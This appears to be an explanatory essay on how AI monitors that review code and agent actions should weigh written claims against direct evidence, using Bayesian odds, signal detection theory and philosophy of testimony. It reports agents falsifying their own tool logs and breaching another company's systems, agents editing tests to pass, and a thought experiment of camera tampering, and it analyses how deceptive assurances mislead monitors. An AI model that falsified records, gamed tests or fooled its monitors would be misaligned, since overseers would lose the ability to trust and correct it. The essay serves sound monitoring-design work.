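# Should an AI monitor trust written claims about the world over its own perception?

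## What an AI monitor is given to judge

An AI monitor is an AI model that judges the work or behaviour of people or other AI systems, and can approve it, flag it, or escalate it to someone with more authority. Companies use monitors because AI systems now write code and take actions faster than people can check them. Much of what a monitor reads is claims about the thing it has to judge, such as a programmer's comment, a label on a box, a tool's report, or an AI agent's summary of what it did. Some of these claims are true and save the monitor a lot of work. Others are mistaken or out of date, and a few are written to deceive it. Philosophers have long asked how far to trust testimony, and engineers now have to decide how much weight a monitor should give these claims against what it can see or check for itself.

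### Where monitors work

Code review is the most familiar case. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which contains the proposed change, a title and a description, and someone reviews it before it joins the program. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the code-hosting site's AI reviewer was doing more than one in five of all reviews there by March 2026, and over 12,000 organisations ran it on every pull request. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic review to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent, so both the author and the reviewer can now be machines. At OpenAI, a reviewer model reads every pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also reviews more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

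Other monitors decide whether an agent, a model that runs commands and edits files by itself, may take an action. Until recently, agents stopped to ask their users before doing anything risky. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer to send those requests to a second model, the monitor. Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, partly because of an experiment with 1,053 paid testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Partway through a coding session, a research vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and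 colleagues, 2026) describes a typical batch of 10,000 actions under OpenAI's equivalent. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox, a restricted environment where commands can do little harm. The monitor reviews the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7.

AI companies also monitor their own agents after the fact. OpenAI's internal monitor reads finished sessions, including the model's reasoning, and passes suspicious ones to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) draws on public disclosures to describe such a system at a generic company: a model flags sessions, filters reduce the number of flags, a further step summarises what is left, and people audit a minority of cases in depth. The human reviewers may well read a summary of a session before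 they read the session itself.

A monitor can judge only what reaches it. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic went unmonitored. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

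### One code change, taken apart

Suppose a programmer at an online shop adds a page where customers can look up an order. The new code takes the order number from the web address and puts it, unaltered, into a database query. This is a well-known vulnerability, and a visitor who types database commands in place of a number may be able to read other customers' records. The monitor receives the diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes. A comment just above the query reads "the input is validated elsewhere." The monitor also receives a security scanner's report that lists no problems, and the programmer's description of the change as small, safe and tested.

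The diff is direct evidence, meaning the thing being judged or a record of it that the claimant could not write. It counts even though the author wrote every line, because the server runs the query as written in the diff. The comment two lines above the query is a written claim, meaning a statement in words about the thing being judged, made by someone or something other than the monitor. The computer skips it. Names in code and the author's summary are also claims. If the author calls a function "validate_order", the name is a claim about what the function does, and the function's body is evidence.

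The scanner's report is harder to classify. If the author pasted it into the description, it is the author's claim about what a scanner found. If the hosting site ran the scanner on this exact version and stored the output where the author cannot edit it, the monitor has direct evidence of the scan and its output. The result "No problems found" is still a claim, now from the scanner instead of the author, and it can be wrong because scanners miss problems.

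AI code reviewers already in use are given both code and written claims about it. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, note that two widely available review tools, PR-Agent and CodeRabbit, put the contributor's own title and description into the model's input alongside the diff. PR-Agent also includes the branch name, and CodeRabbit includes the commit messages (the short notes that programmers attach to each saved step). GitHub's reviewer also reads linked issues and pull requests, which is useful because some code looks reasonable on its own but doesn't do what the project asked for. A monitor that ignored all the text would lose this information about what people wanted from the code.

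The comment in the example may well be true. Whether the query is dangerous depends on code outside the diff, and a monitor that sees just the diff can only believe or doubt the comment. A monitor with the whole codebase can look at the place where the validation is supposed to happen. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the repository and run code than when it had the diff alone. For a reviewer with that access, the comment is mostly useful as a hint about where to look.

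### What "perception" can mean for a language model

People can usually tell whether they saw something or were told about it. The form of a language model's input gives it little help in making that distinction. Software splits all text into short pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, converts patches of an image into lists of the same kind and processes them together with the text. Markers in the input separate a user's message from a tool's output, but they only show which channel a passage came through, and a tool that fetches a web page will return whatever a stranger wrote on it.

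"Perception" has to mean something like working from the thing itself. A monitor perceives in this sense when it reads the shop's code and follows the order number from the web address to the query, or when it looks at a screenshot of the finished page. It can also run a test, such as sending a malformed order number to a copy of the site and seeing what comes back. Running a test has an advantage over reading because the monitor chooses what to check, so the author has less chance to prepare the answer. But the result still comes back as text, and if the monitor runs only the tests the author supplied, a pass is weaker evidence because the author decided what was worth testing.

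An input's value as evidence depends on who wrote it and who else could have written or altered it, not on whether it is text or an image. A line that the operating system wrote to a protected log is direct evidence, even though it is text. A photograph of a door with a notice reading "inspected" shows only a claim that the inspection took place. A screenshot that the monitor takes itself is evidence about the page, but the value of one that the author attaches depends on the author's honesty. Even a log of commands can be falsified. Charnock and colleagues report that, in the OpenAI incident, agents had falsified records of their own tool use in roughly 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators reviewed.

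The two companies that let a monitor approve agents' actions show it different information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they can carry text from outsiders. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. In Anthropic's tests, restoring the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the monitor perform worse on a set of overeager actions. Showing it only the commands let the fewest dangerous actions through, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

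The monitor described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* gets more information. It sees the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, but rarely does. Anthropic has since moved partly towards checking too, by giving its monitor facts that the agent does not report, such as whether a repository is public or holds unsaved work. Anthropic says that after changes mainly of this kind, its monitor missed 7% of synthetic attacks, down from 12%.

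### Assurances, alarms and errors

Claims pull a monitor in one of two directions. An assurance is a claim that something is safe, checked or done, and the comment, the clean scan and the author's summary are all assurances. An alarm is a claim that something is unsafe, missing or broken. Had the scanner warned of a hole in the query, that would have been an alarm. (When the monitor itself objects, it raises a flag.)

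The monitor can also make two kinds of error. It can let a bad item through (a miss) or flag a good one (a false positive, or false alarm). In March 2026, Anthropic measured both for its monitor, which missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses the company examined, the monitor had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permitting more than it did. For example, "clean up the PR" does not obviously authorise overwriting the project's history.

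A monitor that believes a false assurance will tend to miss a fault, and one that believes a false alarm will flag sound work. A monitor can also err by disbelieving true claims. If it ignores a true alarm, the fault gets through, and if it ignores a true assurance, such as one that validation happens elsewhere, the shop's programmer has to defend code that was fine.

### Telling skill from readiness to flag

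If the monitor flags fewer changes when reassuring comments are added, it may have become worse at telling flawed code from sound code, or it may just have become more willing to approve either. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, measures these two effects separately.

The theory supposes that each item leaves the monitor with some level of suspicion, and that the monitor flags whatever lies above a threshold. Good items form one bell curve along the scale of suspicion and bad items form another, further up, with the same spread. The curves overlap, which is why errors happen. Let H be the share of bad items that the monitor flags and F the share of good items that it flags. Then

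d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = ½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard normal units, that is, into the point on a standard bell curve below which that share lies. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The decision criterion, c, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. At zero the monitor leans neither way, and a lower value means that it is readier to accept. Many textbooks reverse the sign; the form here is the one that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, use for models that judge answers about images.

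Suppose a monitor reviews 100 flawed and 100 sound code changes. Without comments, it flags 80 of the flawed changes and 20 of the sound ones. With a reassuring comment in each, it flags 65 and 10. As the first two rows of the table show, d′ hardly changes, while c drops by almost half a unit. The monitor distinguishes flawed from sound changes about as well as before, but it accepts changes more readily and misses 35 flawed ones instead of 20. Most of this shift would not show in overall accuracy, which falls only from 80% to 77.5% and would even rise if flawed changes were rare.

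| Monitor | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, no comments | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Example, reassuring comments | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.67 | −0.45 |
| Anthropic, first stage only | 0.934 | 0.085 | 2.88 | 0.07 |
| Anthropic, both stages | 0.83 | 0.004 | 3.61 | −0.85 |

The lower rows apply the same formulas to the error rates that Anthropic published. Its monitor first runs a fast filter instructed to lean towards blocking, then a slower pass, with written reasoning, over whatever the filter flagged. The second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% but greatly reduced false positives. By these formulas, it seems to have improved discrimination and also shifted the monitor strongly towards accepting actions. The values are rough because H is based on only 52 dangerous actions.

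The right value for each number depends on the job. Trębacz and colleagues want a model that grades code during training to catch as many mistakes as it can, even if it is over-sensitive. For a reviewer that works alongside programmers, they want fewer false positives, even if it misses some mistakes, because people stop using a noisy tool. A claim that carries real information, and that the monitor uses well, should raise d′. A claim that only makes the monitor flag more or less readily moves c. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests on code, reassuring and alarming context mostly changed how readily models flagged code, and did not make them better at finding the flaws.

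## Should perception come first? The argument and its objections

The simplest rule for a monitor is to believe what it can see over what someone has written. If a comment describes a query as safe and the code shows that it isn't, the monitor should go by the code. The argument for this rule has four steps:

1. A written claim costs almost nothing to write, whether or not it is true.
2. Direct evidence is harder to fake.
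3. A monitor exists for the cases in which the claimant may be wrong or dishonest.
4. So where a claim and the direct evidence conflict, perception should win.

A very similar argument is more than three centuries old. In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume credits it to the churchman John Tillotson, who used it against the doctrine that Christ is really present in the bread and wine of communion. Tillotson argued that Scripture gets its authority from the testimony of apostles who saw miracles. That testimony was never more reliable than the apostles' own eyesight, and it weakens as it passes from person to person. It therefore can't outweigh what a churchgoer sees on the altar, because, in Hume's words, "a weaker evidence can never destroy a stronger."

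Tillotson assumed that whoever is looking now is at least as well placed as the original witness, which is often false. If someone saw a car crash up close and described it to an honest friend, that friend is a better source than a passer-by who glimpsed the crash from across the street. Likewise, a programmer who knows the whole codebase may be better placed than a monitor that has only the diff.

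### Testing the premises

The first premise is right about effort, since "The input is validated elsewhere" takes the same few seconds to type whether or not anything validates the input. But a claim that takes little effort to write can still be informative, because most people who write such comments have no reason to lie. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, a survey of how people protect themselves against misinformation, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) point out that a speaker who wants to produce some effect should say whatever is most likely to produce it, true or false. They add that the truth is usually easier to manage when it would work equally well.

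A lie can also hurt the liar later, if someone discovers it. A programmer who will work with the same team for years has much more reputation to lose than someone using an account opened yesterday. It's not clear that an AI agent whose session ends with the task has anything to lose. The premise is strongest for writers who will never be held accountable for their claims. It also covers some honest errors, because a comment can go out of date without breaking anything that would force someone to fix it.

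The second premise holds for most code, which is hard to fake because the only way to make a query behave safely is to write a safe one. But the monitor can still misunderstand genuine code, or take a genuine record as proof of something it doesn't record. Some evidence also reaches the monitor through an instrument, such as a camera or a test suite, that another party may be able to alter.

As for the third premise, a monitor does have to reach its own view. If its verdict just follows the author's account, the company learns only what the author already told it. But the monitor's purpose doesn't affect whether a particular claim is true. Most of the work monitors review is fine, and they also exist to let that work through. Their purpose is a reason to care more about some errors than others, and so to flag more or less readily.

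Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would apply only where the claim and the evidence conflict. At the online shop, the diff and the comment about validation elsewhere can both be correct. Hume describes a similar case, in which an Indian prince refused to believe the first reports he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", although the reports were true. He adds in a footnote that the prince had experienced only a warm climate, so he couldn't know what water would do in a cold one. The reports went beyond his experience without contradicting it. Likewise, a monitor that has seen only the diff would overstate what it has seen if it treated the comment as refuted.

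### What philosophers of testimony would have a monitor do

Most philosophers accept that people can learn from what others tell them. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, describes the dispute as one about how and when they do. Hume thought that trust in testimony has to be justified by experience. He argued that people believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and that belief should be weaker where that experience is mixed. He suggests subtracting the contrary cases from the favourable ones. A hundred favourable cases against fifty contrary ones leave a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one justify a fairly strong expectation.

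Hume also says we should be suspicious when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak too hesitantly or too forcefully. A monitor that followed Hume would record how often each kind of claim from each source had turned out to be true, and would discount claims from interested parties. Much of what it reads comes from such parties, since authors generally want their work approved.

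Hume's modern successors are reductionists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines reductionism as the view that a hearer needs positive reasons to think testimony reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. Global reductionists look for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect it. Checking Alice's word may require Bill's, checking Bill's may require Carly's, and no one has time to confirm more than a small fraction of what they have heard about history or medicine. Elizabeth Fricker, herself a reductionist, argued that "testimony in general" is the wrong category, because people are far more reliable about some subjects than others. Local reductionists therefore want reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular topic and occasion.

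The local version is practical for a monitor. A company can find out how often one scanner's clean reports were wrong, whereas an average over all comments, scans and agents' summaries would reveal little about any one of them. Coady's worry about time is also less serious here, because a system that reviews thousands of changes a day and can open the files can check many more claims than a person can. The ban on reasons that rest on testimony is harder to satisfy, because a language model learned most of what it knows from things people wrote. Its confidence that scanners usually work may come from what scanner companies say about them. A record of checked claims would give it a better reason for that confidence.

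Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they are entitled to rely on both tendencies. Testimony sometimes fails, but so does eyesight. His successors, non-reductionists such as Coady, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is some undefeated reason to think the testimony false. Critics reply that this permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook that seems to say, in English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the notebook but also lacks any reason to believe it.

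A monitor built on Reid's principle would accept the shop programmer's comment unless something counted against it. If the mere possibility of a dishonest author counts, the monitor no longer trusts by default, but if it doesn't, the monitor will pass anything a careful liar submits. Reid's reason for trusting by default is also weaker here, because he was describing human nature, and an AI agent's honesty depends on how a company trained it.

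Reductionists and non-reductionists disagree mainly about claims that the monitor cannot check. If the code contradicts the comment, both have grounds to doubt the comment, the non-reductionist because the contradiction is a reason for doubt and the reductionist because the code is evidence against it.

Lackey's own view draws on both sides. In positions of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hearer needs enough reason for trust to make relying on the speaker not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. A monitor can meet only the first condition. The second is up to whoever builds the system, who can choose a good scanner and make sure its output reaches the monitor unaltered.

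Sperber and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which guard against misinformation. They say this vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, not of trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but keep half an eye on everyone's path and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. If they watched only when there was cause for alarm, they would have no way of noticing the cause. Similarly, a monitor told to believe claims unless something looks wrong must already be looking in order to notice a problem.

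Some experiments seem to show that people are more credulous than this. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues gave people invented-sounding definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Distracting people during the signal made them more likely to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed first and checked afterwards. But participants could conclude nothing further from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When later experimenters used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.

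Sperber and colleagues argue that a trustworthy informant must be both competent and benevolent, and that neither quality is fixed. In their example, one can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. A monitor could likewise trust a programmer about what the shop wants from the new page, but less about whether the page needs more review. Tone is probably a poor guide to either quality. In the research they review, even trained people were bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour. That research is about faces and gestures, but a language model can easily produce fluent, confident prose.

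They also discuss the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between telling and showing. If someone says there is a seashell in their pocket, the listener has to take their word for it unless the speaker opens the pocket. A comment that names the file and function where validation happens is closer to opening the pocket, because the monitor can look there and then no longer depend on the author's honesty.

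### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened, as it should have, to lower the pressure. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for two hours and 22 minutes. *The Need For Change* (1979), the official report by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, estimates that about 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, over a third of the system's capacity.

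A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the plant's owners had installed the light in response to the same kind of valve failure a year earlier. This time, the light helped to hide that the valve was stuck.

Other readings pointed to a leak. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve as a sign that the valve was open, and recorded temperatures reached 285°F. The shift supervisor explained that the pipe usually ran hot because of a small leak, and that he expected it to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened. Eleven minutes in, an alarm signalled high water in the reactor building's sump. Pressure in the cooling system was also falling, and kept falling after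 emergency pumps started adding water.

The operators were also relying on a real measurement, so this was not simply a victory of a claim over perception. The water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, was high and rising. They took this to mean that the system had plenty of water, and they had been trained to avoid filling it completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. In fact, water in the reactor was turning to steam, and the steam was pushing the remaining water into the tank, so the level rose while the core was losing the water that covered it. The plant's technical superintendent, who arrived about 45 minutes into the accident, said he had never seen the level so high with the pressure so low.

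The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island put much of the blame on training, confusing procedures and a control room where more than 100 alarms sounded early on. The operators had a simple test available, which was to close the block valve, a second valve that could shut off the same line. During a conference call shortly after six, an engineer from the reactor's manufacturer asked whether anyone had closed it. When the operators finally did, at 6:22, pressure began to rise. The commission could not establish whether the engineer's question prompted them. One operator testified that they closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do.

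Nobody had lied, and the light worked as its designers intended. The operators mistook a record of a command for a record of its result. An AI monitor can make the same mistake if it reads in an agent's log that the agent ran a backup command and concludes that a backup exists. Even if the log is protected and accurate, the monitor would still need to look for the backup.

### A pilot in cloud

A pilot flying through cloud can't see the horizon and may feel certain that the wings are level when they aren't. When the head starts to turn, fluid in the inner ear's balance organs lags behind, which produces the sensation of turning. In a long, steady turn the fluid catches up and the sensation fades. If the pilot then levels the wings, the fluid keeps moving and the aircraft seems to bank the other way. A pilot who corrects for that feeling will steer back into the turn and may lose height until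 the aircraft hits the ground.

Flight instructors teach pilots to trust their instruments. The attitude indicator, a dial with an artificial horizon, uses a gyroscope to show how far the aircraft is tilted. It is less immediate than the pilot's sense of balance, but the pilot should trust it when the two disagree. Engineers have tested it for flying when the pilot can't see outside, and the inner ear fails in a known way in those conditions.

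Attitude indicators can also fail, so pilots check them against the altimeter, the compass and the other instruments rather than always believing them. In many older light aircraft, an engine-driven pump powers the attitude indicator and electricity powers the turn indicator, so one fault is unlikely to disable both. If the two disagree, the pilot has reason to suspect one of them. If several instruments agree with each other but not with the pilot's bodily sense of motion, the instruments are almost certainly right.

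An AI monitor may itself perceive some things poorly. Suppose a monitor often miscounts small objects in crowded photographs, and its count of boxes on a shelf differs from the figure in a well-kept stock record. The photograph is direct evidence, but the monitor reads it poorly, so the record may well be the better source. The monitor could also ask for a closer photograph. Step four of the argument equates the evidence with the monitor's perception of it, but in this case the monitor may have misperceived the evidence.

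### The vault and its camera

The pilot's instruments can break, but nothing is manipulating their readings to please the pilot. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a situation that is worse in this respect, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owners watch through a camera. A prediction model forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system searches for a sequence whose forecast looks good to people.

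Some of those sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and leave a fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The videos look the same to the owners, and if they are identical, closer inspection won't help. The search can find the bad sequences without any intent to deceive, because it selects for a video that looks good, and a false video can look as good as a true one.

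The obvious response is to add cameras, including cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are sensible, but they don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system might defeat them all. They also think it would be dangerous and unstable if people had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

When perception fails most completely, as with a tampered camera, the proposed remedy is testimony, in the form of an honest report from the model that predicts what the camera will show. To forecast the tampered picture, the model must in some sense represent the fact that the picture will be false. If the owners could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject the bad plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

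Getting that testimony is the hard part. One could train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions, on simple scenes where people know the right answers, and hope that it stays truthful on harder ones. But two kinds of reporter would score equally well in training, because they give the same answers on simple scenes. One translates what the model has worked out into terms people understand, while the other predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If the camera falsely shows the diamond in place, the second reporter will say that it is safe. Its answers then only repeat the camera's evidence, so a monitor that counted them as a second source would become more confident for no reason. Human mistakes in the training answers would make the problem worse, since the second reporter reproduces those too.

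The vault is a thought experiment, and the systems that monitors now watch are much simpler. But the same basic situation can arise in them. A coding agent that can edit its own tests can make them pass without fixing the program, and agents in the OpenAI incident falsified their own records.

### Reliability and control

No fixed ranking of perception and written claims works in all these cases. A monitor does better to consider which source is more reliable on the specific question and who controls each one.

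The valve light reliably showed the command sent to the valve, but not the valve's actual state. This failure had nothing to do with who controlled the light, so a rule against trusting interested parties would not have caught it. Hume's method runs into trouble with the vault's camera, which might have a perfect record. A good record is a reason for trust only as long as the conditions that produced it continue. If the system under review can now alter the camera and benefits from doing so, a thousand accurate pictures from before are little evidence that the next one will be accurate. Tampering also becomes more worthwhile as people rely more on the channel. A company that tells its monitor to ignore comments and believe screenshots gives dishonest authors a reason to forge screenshots.

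Perception first is still a reasonable starting point for a monitor that knows little about its sources, because an author can usually control a comment more freely than the code's behaviour. Once the monitor knows more, it is a poor rule for settling conflicts. At the online shop, the programmer controls the comment, the description and any tests that came with the change, so if all three suggest that the order page is safe, they count as one source. The hosting site's own scan counts separately because it comes from someone else, and a test that the monitor chooses and runs itself also counts separately.

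## How much a written claim should count

A written claim should count for as much as it helps to tell flawed changes from safe ones, which probability theory can define exactly. If safe changes often include the comment "the input is validated elsewhere" and flawed changes seldom do, the comment is evidence that the change to the shop's order page is safe. If the comment is equally common in both, a monitor learns nothing from it, however sincere it sounds.

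### Odds and likelihood ratios

Call a flawed change F, a safe one S and a piece of evidence E. By Bayes' theorem, once the monitor has seen the evidence, the chance of a flaw is P(E | F) × P(F) / P(E), and the chance that the change is safe is P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E):

P(F | E) / P(S | E) = [P(F) / P(S)] × [P(E | F) / P(E | S)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of a flaw after seeing the evidence. They equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence appears with flawed changes than with safe ones. A ratio above 1 makes a flaw more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. For an assurance, the ratio is P(claim | flawed) / P(claim | safe).

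A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, provided it is independent of the first both among flawed changes and among safe ones. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Alan Turing used this method to break codes in 1941. I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with him, writes in *Weight of Evidence* that the final log-odds equal the "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence". Turing measured this weight in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor multiplying the odds, so doubling the odds adds about 3 decibans. Good thought one deciban was about the smallest difference that human judgement could notice.

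When there are only two possible answers, a monitor that is 80% sure of one should switch only if the source contradicting it is right more than 80% of the time. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) trained a model to approximate this rule. But the small models tested in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) moved towards a suggested answer even when told that the source of the suggestion was never right.

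### The order page in numbers

Suppose 5% of changes like the one to the shop's order page contain a serious flaw, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. The monitor reads the code and finds it suspicious, which happens four times as often with flawed changes as with safe ones. The odds rise to 4 to 19, a 17% chance of a flaw. The change is still probably safe, because flaws are rare.

Now the monitor reads the comment. Suppose authors write such an assurance on 60% of safe changes and 10% of flawed ones, because many people who forget to validate an input never think about validation. The likelihood ratio is one sixth, so the chance of a flaw falls to about 3%. In decibans, the sum is −12.8 + 6.0 − 7.8 = −14.6.

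Those figures don't account for deliberate deception. Suppose one flawed change in five comes from a deceiver who always writes the assurance. Then 28% of flawed changes carry it (all of the deceivers' changes and a tenth of the others), and a change with the assurance has about a 9% chance of being flawed. If every flawed change comes from such a deceiver, that chance is about 26%, which is higher than before the monitor read the comment.

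| Flawed changes written by deceivers | Flawed changes with the assurance | Safe changes with it | Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 0.17 | −7.8 | 3.4% |
| One in five | 28% | 60% | 0.47 | −3.3 | 8.9% |
| All | 100% | 60% | 1.67 | +2.2 | 26.0% |

In the middle row, once the monitor reads the assurance, the chance of an honest mistake falls from about 14% to 2.6%, but the chance of a deceiver's flaw rises from 3.5% to 6.4%. This assumes that deceivers' flaws are as visible in the code as anyone else's, which is generous to the monitor. An assurance is no evidence against deliberate sabotage if deceivers write one at least as often as honest authors do, and a competent deceiver will. With these numbers, the assurance stops lowering the overall chance of a flaw once deceivers write about 56% of flawed changes.

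A missing assurance also counts as evidence if honest authors usually write one. If no authors are deceptive, 90% of flawed changes and 40% of safe ones lack the comment, so a missing comment raises the chance of a flaw from 17% to 32%. Economists have studied the same effect in people who choose what to disclose. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) explain in *Verification Required* that withholding evidence looks suspicious when the evidence is easy to provide and check, but silence is ambiguous when checking is hard.

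These rates can change in response to the monitor. In a game that Mahmud and colleagues designed, one language model describes something, such as a used car, to another that can check only some of the claims. The describing models switched between fabricating, exaggerating and omitting details depending on what the other model could verify. If a monitor starts approving everything that carries an assurance, the 10% in the example will soon change.

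Authors also report evidence instead of just vouching for their work. Suppose the author writes that an outside firm audited the query, and that a real audit would favour the query being safe by a million to one. The monitor has only the author's word that the audit took place. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning by the physicist Giulio D'Agostini, works out how much such a report can count. It defines a "lie factor", λ, as the chance that someone reports the evidence when it doesn't exist, divided by the chance that they report it when it does. However strong the evidence would be, the report can't favour the conclusion by more than 1/λ. If authors who had no audit are a hundredth as likely to claim one as authors who had one, the claim is worth at most 100 to 1, and a more thorough audit would not raise that limit. Ten reports of weaker evidence, each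 worth 10 to 1, can together be worth far more, but only if they are independent.

### Counting the same claim twice

Suppose the author repeats the assurance in the comment, the description and the commit message. A monitor that multiplies the odds by one sixth once for each will put the chance of a flaw at 0.1%. But if the author just copied the sentence, the second and third copies add no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 3%.

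Repetition can even be a bad sign. In the case where deceivers write one flawed change in five, suppose they put the assurance in all three places, while honest authors decide about each place separately. About 20% of flawed changes and 22% of safe ones then carry all three assurances, so together they give almost no evidence that a change is safe. The chance of a flaw is 16% after all three, compared with 9% after a single assurance.

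Claims from different sources can also depend on one another. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes sources that use the same evidence, sources that confer and sources with a shared background. In its example, a friend's forecast of a storm raises your belief in it from 50% to 68%. If a second friend agrees after seeing a different weather report, your belief should rise to 82%, but if both friends saw the same report, it should rise only to 76%. It still rises in that case because the second friend's agreement makes it more likely that the first passed the report on correctly.

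A monitor can encounter all three kinds of dependence. If a scanner skips any line that a comment marks as validated, its clean report depends on the comment, and counting both as evidence counts the author's claim twice. If a second AI reviewer reads the first one's verdict before giving its own, the two verdicts are not independent. Two reviewers built on the same model are also likely to miss the same problems.

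The comment may also influence the monitor's own reading of the code. If the monitor sees "validated elsewhere" before it judges the query, the 4 to 1 in the example may already reflect the comment. Judging the code first, with the comments removed, would avoid this.

Summaries hide connections between sources. If an agent tells the monitor that several tools found no problem, the monitor can't see whether the tools worked independently. Pilditch and colleagues show that a Bayesian network, the standard method for calculating how much evidence should count, doesn't solve this. Someone has to supply the summary's weight as an input, but that weight is what the monitor needs to calculate. It is better to give the monitor the original reports.

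Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Dependencies in evidential reports*, argue that dependence between reports can make them more informative, for instance when they conflict. If a scanner usually accepts comments that say a query is safe but flags a query despite such a comment, its alarm should count for more.

### What a signature adds

A monitor can identify who made a claim from a cryptographic signature, or from a log that only one program can write to. This helps it weigh the claim, because the likelihood ratio depends on who could have written it. Suppose all the deceivers in the example are outsiders, and a signature shows that one of the shop's own programmers wrote the comment. The monitor can then use the figures for the case without deceivers, and the chance of a flaw drops from 9% to about 3%.

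The programmer can still be wrong. C2PA, a coalition that sets a standard for signed records of where digital files came from, says that provenance information "alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". These records can show that a trusted party signed a photograph and that nobody has altered it since, but the scene may have been staged.

Malicious software can also carry valid signatures. In May 2026, attackers released 84 malicious packages (bundles of code that other programs reuse) through a legitimate project's own release system. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for recording how software is built, explains that the packages had valid signatures and records that correctly named the project and release process. The attackers' code was running inside that process. A monitor that checked only whether the packages came from the expected place would have approved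 them.

Other evidence could have exposed the attack. The release runs that published the packages had ended in failure, and SLSA says that an alert on packages published by failed runs would have caught them within minutes. It also recommends that independent parties rebuild packages from the source code on their own machines, where the build process allows an exact comparison. The comparison would reveal tampering with the original build, but not a flaw already in the source.

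### When a check is worth its cost

If the monitor would otherwise approve a change, it should check it when

(chance of a flaw) × (chance the check finds it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check

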